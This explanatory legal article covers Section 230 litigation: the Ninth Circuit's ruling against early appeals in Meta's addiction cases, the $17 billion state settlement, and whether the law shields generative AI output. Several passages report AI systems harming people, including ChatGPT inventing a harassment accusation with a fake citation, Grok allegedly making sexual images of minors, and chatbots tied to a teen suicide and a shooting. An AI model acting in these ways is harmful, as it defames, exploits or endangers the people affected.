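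In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, published on FindLaw, the judges held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and dismissed the appeals.

Meta's best textual argument relied on Section 230's statement that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. Meta argued that if the second half blocks liability, the first half should do something more, such as block the lawsuit itself. The judges answered that Congress might have wanted to cover suits for court orders as well as damages, or might have repeated itself. They also noted that Congress had added the sentence late in the drafting, as one of several "minor modifications."

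Their comparison with other laws is more convincing. In a statute that protects certain charitable annuities from antitrust suits, Congress expressly granted "immunity from suit" and a right to avoid the cost of trial and discovery (the exchange of documents and testimony). Section 230 contains nothing so explicit. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

For a small website, the ruling removes some of the value of early dismissal, which NetChoice presents as one of the law's main benefits. A trial judge can still dismiss a case on the complaint alone. But if a judge mistakenly lets the roofer sue the neighborhood forum over a user's post, the forum may now have to pay for discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court can correct the mistake. The forum may settle to avoid that expense, even though it should have won.

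A party can also appeal early if the trial judge certifies an important legal question and the appeals court agrees to take it. Meta sought permission for such an appeal in the casino-games litigation. In the addiction cases, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to certify her first ruling, and Meta did not ask her to certify the later ones.

Cope (2026) criticized the decision on EFF's behalf in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, arguing that Meta can afford years of litigation but smaller services will delete lawful posts to avoid it. EFF also pointed to the Ninth Circuit's 2008 Roommates.com decision, in which a larger panel wrote that Section 230 must protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles." The 2026 opinion cites Roommates.com for other points but does not discuss that sentence. The court said its earlier references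 to immunity from suit were not binding because none of those cases had decided whether a company could appeal early.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, welcomed the ruling. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) says that companies try hard to avoid discovery because it forces them to release internal documents. It adds that separate appeals at each stage would make cases longer and more expensive. EPIC reported on August 24 that Meta had asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

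EFF is probably right about the cost to small sites, and EPIC is right that the same delay would have kept Meta's documents from plaintiffs with valid claims. Congress could amend the law to allow early appeals, but the Ninth Circuit was being asked to find a right to them in a text that does not mention one.

The judges did not decide whether Section 230 protects endless scrolling, notifications or any other feature. Judge Gonzalez Rogers can still change her mind. She had expressed "skepticism" about claims that the companies failed to warn users, and had let those claims continue only "for now."

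### The Los Angeles verdict and the states' settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said social media addiction had caused her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* reports that the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

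Six million dollars is very little to Meta and Google, but thousands of other plaintiffs are waiting. In June Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argued that the woman was addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves.

The Next Web's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* reports that a 15-year-old from Florida withdrew his claims against Meta shortly before a trial due to start on July 27. Meta paid him nothing, though he had just settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap.

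Meta also lost in the highest courts of Massachusetts and Nevada in April. In the Massachusetts case, Meta obtained an extension until August 10 to seek review by the U.S. Supreme Court, according to that court's docket in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Massachusetts* (2026). Nevada's high court rejected Meta's attempt to stop the state's suits over Instagram, Facebook and Messenger.

Meta asked the Supreme Court to review the Nevada decision. It argues in its petition that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect choices about how to display posts, including how many to show and when to notify people about them. By Meta's count, courts have split eight to four in its favor on the scope of Section 230.

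The states' federal trial against Meta began in Oakland on August 18 and ended in a settlement eight days later. Under the main terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide like counts from them and offer a feed without personalization.

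These are changes to the product, and few require Meta to judge individual posts. They also go further than some plaintiffs could have gone in court, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers had said injured users could not sue over default time limits, among other things.

Meta will pay about $12 billion to $17 billion over ten years, depending largely on whether TikTok, Snap and YouTube accept similar limits. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day and that Meta denied any liability.

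Meta signed the agreement 15 days after losing its appeal in the Ninth Circuit, but the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, and Meta had other reasons to settle. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. Meta had also estimated the possible penalties at up to $1.4 trillion, though legal experts considered that figure very unlikely, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

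Nevada and Massachusetts joined the settlement, so the Supreme Court has much less reason to hear Meta's Nevada petition, which the company had called an ideal chance to resolve the disagreement among courts. The settlement does not cover lawsuits by private individuals and school districts, so those plaintiffs can still ask courts to decide which design features fall outside Section 230.

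## Whether Section 230 covers what AI systems generate

Both sides in the disputes over feeds and app stores could agree on who had made the videos, posts and games, but the authorship of a chatbot's answer is itself in dispute. Generative AI systems respond to prompts with new text, images or other media, using patterns learned from huge quantities of other people's work. Section 230(c)(1) covers only information "provided by another information content provider," so courts have to decide whether a chatbot's answer came from someone else or whether the company that runs the chatbot helped create it.

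### A quotation, a summary and a picture

If a neighbor asks an AI search tool about the roofer from the earlier examples, the tool might quote the forum user's false post word for word, with a link. Section 230 very probably protects the company behind the tool in this case, because someone else wrote the lie and the tool did what a search engine does. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that courts are comfortable treating the extraction of quotes and snippets as hosting or curating other people's content.

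Now suppose the tool summarizes the post and adds that a court convicted the roofer of fraud, which the forum user never wrote. The roofer would sue over that claim, and because the AI system supplied it, the company would probably lose its protection under the material contribution test. A faithful summary is a closer case, because the tool would have chosen the words but the accusation would still be the forum user's.

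A German court has already ruled on a case similar to the false summary. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The system had apparently confused the publishers with disreputable companies, though none of the linked sources connected them. The court treated the overview as Google's own content. The ruling does not bind American courts, but they would ask a similar question about where the accusation came from.

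An image made on request is a harder case. A user who dislikes the roofer asks for a realistic picture of him in handcuffs and gets one. The company can argue that the user thought up the falsehood and that its software only followed the instruction, as a word processor would. The roofer can answer that the software, unlike a word processor, drew the picture. An illustrator who produces a libelous picture for a client can be liable along with the client. The company's position would be much weaker if the user had asked only for a picture of the roofer at work and the system had added the handcuffs.

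*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* (Miller, 2026) describes a case that could test this. Three teenagers from Tennessee are suing xAI, a NetChoice member, alleging that its Grok chatbot turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material. If so, Grok added what made the images unlawful, regardless of who requested it.

Congress has dealt with part of this problem separately. In the record of the March 2026 hearing that Lima-Strong published, Ted Cruz pointed out that a recent law already bans non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and gives victims a way to have them taken down. The law did not amend Section 230.

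### The argument that companies are responsible for the output

At the *Gonzalez* argument in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content and is not protected by Section 230. He was leading up to a question about recommendations and asked the lawyer to assume the point, so the remark is not a ruling and is only weak evidence of his view. But he described the limit of the law's protection using the same verbs NetChoice had cited to show its breadth.

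The law's two authors agreed with him. *AI chatbots won't enjoy tech's legal shield, Section 230 authors say* quotes Ron Wyden as saying that tools like ChatGPT should not have the law's protection and that "it isn't a particularly close call." In May 2023, Chris Cox, who was on NetChoice's board, gave McCarty Carino (2023) the same answer in *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots*. She asked him about a case in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Cox said Section 230 "clearly would not protect that."

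That September, Wyden and Cox (2023), who wrote Section 230, said that the law does not protect anyone who creates content, even in part, and that generative AI applications "by definition, create content." Cox's view deserves some extra weight because it runs against the interests of the NetChoice members that build AI models. But "by definition" goes a little far, because a chatbot that copies a paragraph from a web page has not created that paragraph.

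A practical objection to coverage seems at least as strong as the textual one. If a forum user libels a roofer, the roofer can still sue the user under Section 230, but if a chatbot invents the libel, there may be no one to sue except the company behind it. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, from January 2026, quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's warning that immunity would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." One could call the chatbot the other "information content provider," but the roofer can't collect damages from it.

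### The argument that the output comes from other people

Jess Miers made the best-known case for coverage in 2023, when she was a lawyer at Chamber of Progress. *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* (Bailey, 2023) summarizes her argument that ChatGPT, like Google Search, is "entirely driven by third-party input" because it produces nothing until a user prompts it. Miers also worried that the many independent developers of similar products could not cope with the volume of litigation that Section 230 normally prevents.

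The precedents on neutral tools offer some support for covering AI output. Courts have often protected software that works the same way for honest and dishonest users, even when a dishonest user does harm with it. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool should qualify too, since its output depends on what the user puts in. The statute's wording also helps the case for covering summaries, because Congress expected protected services to "digest" content, and it is hard to digest an article without using some new words.

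But a prompt is often just a question. The neighbor who asked whether the roofer was honest did not supply the claim that the roofer had been convicted of fraud, and neither did the people whose writing trained the model, unless one of them had made the same accusation. "Defamation by chatbot," an article in the *Daily Journal*, addresses the related claim that chatbots only "remix" existing text. It repeats Volokh's reply that people also write by rearranging words they have come across and can still commit libel. The neutral-tool argument works best for the handcuffs picture, where the user asked for the falsehood.

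Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. She told Reason that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing" and that this makes the developers at least partial creators of the output, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. She would like a new immunity designed for generative AI. She finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it has built reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

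EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230*, published in February 2026, takes a position between these two. It says the law protects a company whose tool aggregates existing information, even defamatory information, but not one whose tool fabricates something harmful. For output that blends the user's contribution with the system's, EFF wants courts to decide case by case and Congress not to intervene for now.

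This is probably the best reading of the statute as it stands. But who contributed what to an answer is a factual question that a judge often can't settle from the complaint. A NetChoice member could therefore be right about Section 230 and still have to hand over its prompts, logs and design documents to prove it.

### What courts have decided so far

Jeremy Ryan, an artist who sold digital collectibles, sued X for suspending seven of his accounts. He argued that X had lost Section 230's protection because it used generative AI to moderate content. Judge William Orrick rejected this argument in December 2024, according to Goldman's *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230*. Whether a person or an AI system had decided to suspend the accounts, the content on them was Ryan's, and removing it was a publisher's decision. *Ryan v. X Corp.* is useful to platforms, but it concerns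 AI used to moderate other people's content rather than to generate content.

Richard Seeborg, a judge in the same federal district, reached the question of AI-generated content in *Bouck v. Meta* on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money in a penny-stock scam that criminals advertised on Facebook. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates additional text and images from an advertiser's message. Seeborg rejected Meta's Section 230 defense at that stage of the case. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' "inspiration," but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta."

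On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of scam. Those plaintiffs had complained that Facebook's algorithms amplified the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim because the scammers alone had created the fraudulent content. The rulings differed because only the plaintiffs in the other case alleged that Meta's software helped write the ads.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies from a user or another source, but not new text. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think Seeborg should have treated the tool as neutral. Their argument would be stronger if the tool had only resized the ads or corrected the grammar, because a tool that embellishes claims still writes the embellishments, even if it does so for every advertiser.

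In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* despite the plaintiffs' earlier victory, under a 1998 law that bars many securities-fraud suits based on state law. The plaintiffs had escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped to make the false statements, but that argument also turned their case into the kind that the 1998 law forbids. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

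These trial-court rulings do not bind other judges, and *Bouck* rested on allegations that were still unproven. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026) still described the treatment of AI features that transform or summarize content as a question of first impression, meaning one that courts have yet to resolve. It advised companies to keep hosting content separate from generating it and to label what their AI produces.

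### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Some AI companies have not tried the Section 230 defense. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users talk with chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A year later Pete Furlong of the Center for Humane Technology, who had worked on the case against the company, told Nolan that Character.AI had raised several defenses but not Section 230. He took this as a sign that companies doubt it would work. Furlong is not neutral, and defendants leave out arguments for many tactical reasons, but his explanation is plausible.

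On May 21, 2025, the trial court ruled that Google could face liability for aiding and abetting Character Technologies. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress filed an amicus brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal and a pause in the case. They argued that the court had contradicted *Taamneh* by basing Google's potential liability on its supply of cloud services. *Taamneh* requires culpable participation in a wrong, not just the sale of ordinary business services. They warned that providers of internet infrastructure would become much more cautious about whom they served.

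The brief's summary does not mention Section 230. *Taamneh* was the more natural argument because Google's part in the case was renting out computers, which is not publishing. The worry about infrastructure is also reasonable, because a cloud company that had to answer for its customers' products would have good reason to turn away small, unproven customers. But Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before they left to start the company, and Google later rehired them both, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). *Taamneh* depended on an arm's-length relationship between the platforms and ISIS, so it helps Google less if the evidence would have shown that Google knew a good deal about what it was supporting.

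No trial tested that. A January 7, 2026, court filing disclosed a settlement among Garcia, Character.AI, the founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

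OpenAI's defense in a more recent case also seems to rest on other grounds. A widow is suing the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's arguments that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that by October 2026 the widow was also disputing a First Amendment defense.

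### NetChoice against the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, tried to settle the question by statute. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) announced their No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on June 14, 2023. The bill would have removed Section 230's protection from civil claims and criminal prosecutions involving "the use or provision of generative AI." The senators gave the example of deepfakes, realistic false images of real people.

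NetChoice criticized the bill the same day in *Lawmakers’ Rush to Introduce AI Regulation Produces Poorly Drafted Legislation*. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, said the bill would endanger autocorrect, content recommendations and search engines. The association called the bill's definition of generative AI circular because it described an AI system that "generates" media. Szabo added that existing law covers AI products, and gave the example of a firm that discriminates in hiring or lending.

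The complaint about circularity is the least important, since most readers would understand the definition. The bill's breadth was a real problem. TechFreedom, a technology think tank, organized a letter against it from groups including the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and Chamber of Progress. TechFreedom warned that any online service could lose its protection if the conduct behind a claim involved generative AI. Suppose the forum user had asked a chatbot to polish his false post about the roofer. On that reading, the roofer could sue the forum, which had no way of knowing about the chatbot. A platform might also lose its defense in a case like Ryan's because it used AI to moderate.

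Szabo's point about existing law is odder, because defamation and negligence law can deal with harmful chatbots only if Section 230 doesn't block the claims, and the bill was meant to remove that obstacle. His examples avoid this problem because a bank that discriminates against borrowers is not being sued as a publisher, so they do little to show that existing law would help someone libeled by a chatbot.

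On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023). In *Congress*, a statement issued that day, NetChoice complained that the bill had never had a hearing and again faulted its definitions.

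Both statements object to how the senators drafted the bill. Neither claims that Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers, and NetChoice does not appear to have taken a public position on this since. Claiming that it does would be awkward for NetChoice while the law's co-author sat on its board and said the opposite.

The bill seems to have no direct successor. Hawley has moved on to creating new liability for AI companies. Edward Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Nextgov, 2026) describes a bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

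### NetChoice's arguments in 2026

NetChoice now defends AI companies mostly with arguments other than Section 230. In April 2026, it told Minnesota legislators that a chatbot liability bill was a "constitutionally suspect speech regulation" (NetChoice, 2026). In May, it objected to an Illinois bill that would have treated AI systems as products subject to strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness. In testimony, it opposed another Illinois bill partly because companies would be liable for "unpredictable AI behaviors that no developer can reasonably foresee" (NetChoice, 2026).

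NetChoice made a fuller statement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. On President Trump's instructions, the FTC (2026) had proposed a policy on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In comments dated July 31, NetChoice (2026) asked the commission to distinguish developers, which train models, from deployers, which build products on top of them. For example, a startup with a customer-service assistant chooses the model, writes its instructions and designs the interface, and the developer may never learn that the assistant exists.

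NetChoice concluded from this that the company offering a product to the public should make the public disclosures, while developers should be able to rely on the technical documentation they give business customers. It also concluded that no company should be held responsible for another company's choices about a model's output if it did not know about or control them. And it said the commission should apply different standards to what developers tell sophisticated business customers and what companies tell consumers.

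The distinction makes sense for disclosure, since a laboratory can't put a notice on a screen it has never seen. It is less helpful when the fault is in the model. If a model tends to invent criminal convictions, the startup may be unable to fix it, and the laboratory may be the only company that can.

NetChoice also cited *Moody* to argue that ranking, filtering and refining expressive outputs are protected editorial activities. Its comments do not mention Section 230, and the First Amendment argument would make a Section 230 defense harder, because a chatbot's answer, unlike the posts in a feed, may have no author other than the developer. TechFreedom's *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) states that when AI systems answer questions, "the developers of those systems speak." A developer that wins on that basis will struggle to argue in a later case that another person provided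 the information.

The split between developers and deployers could complicate Section 230 cases too. Suppose the startup's assistant tells a customer that the roofer is a convicted fraudster. The startup could argue that the words came from the laboratory's model, making the laboratory "another information content provider." The laboratory could blame the startup's instructions. The statute's definition of that term covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part," so a court could hold that both companies created the statement. But if the court accepted the startup's argument, Section 230 would protect the company that dealt with the public, and NetChoice told the FTC that this company should owe the public a disclosure.
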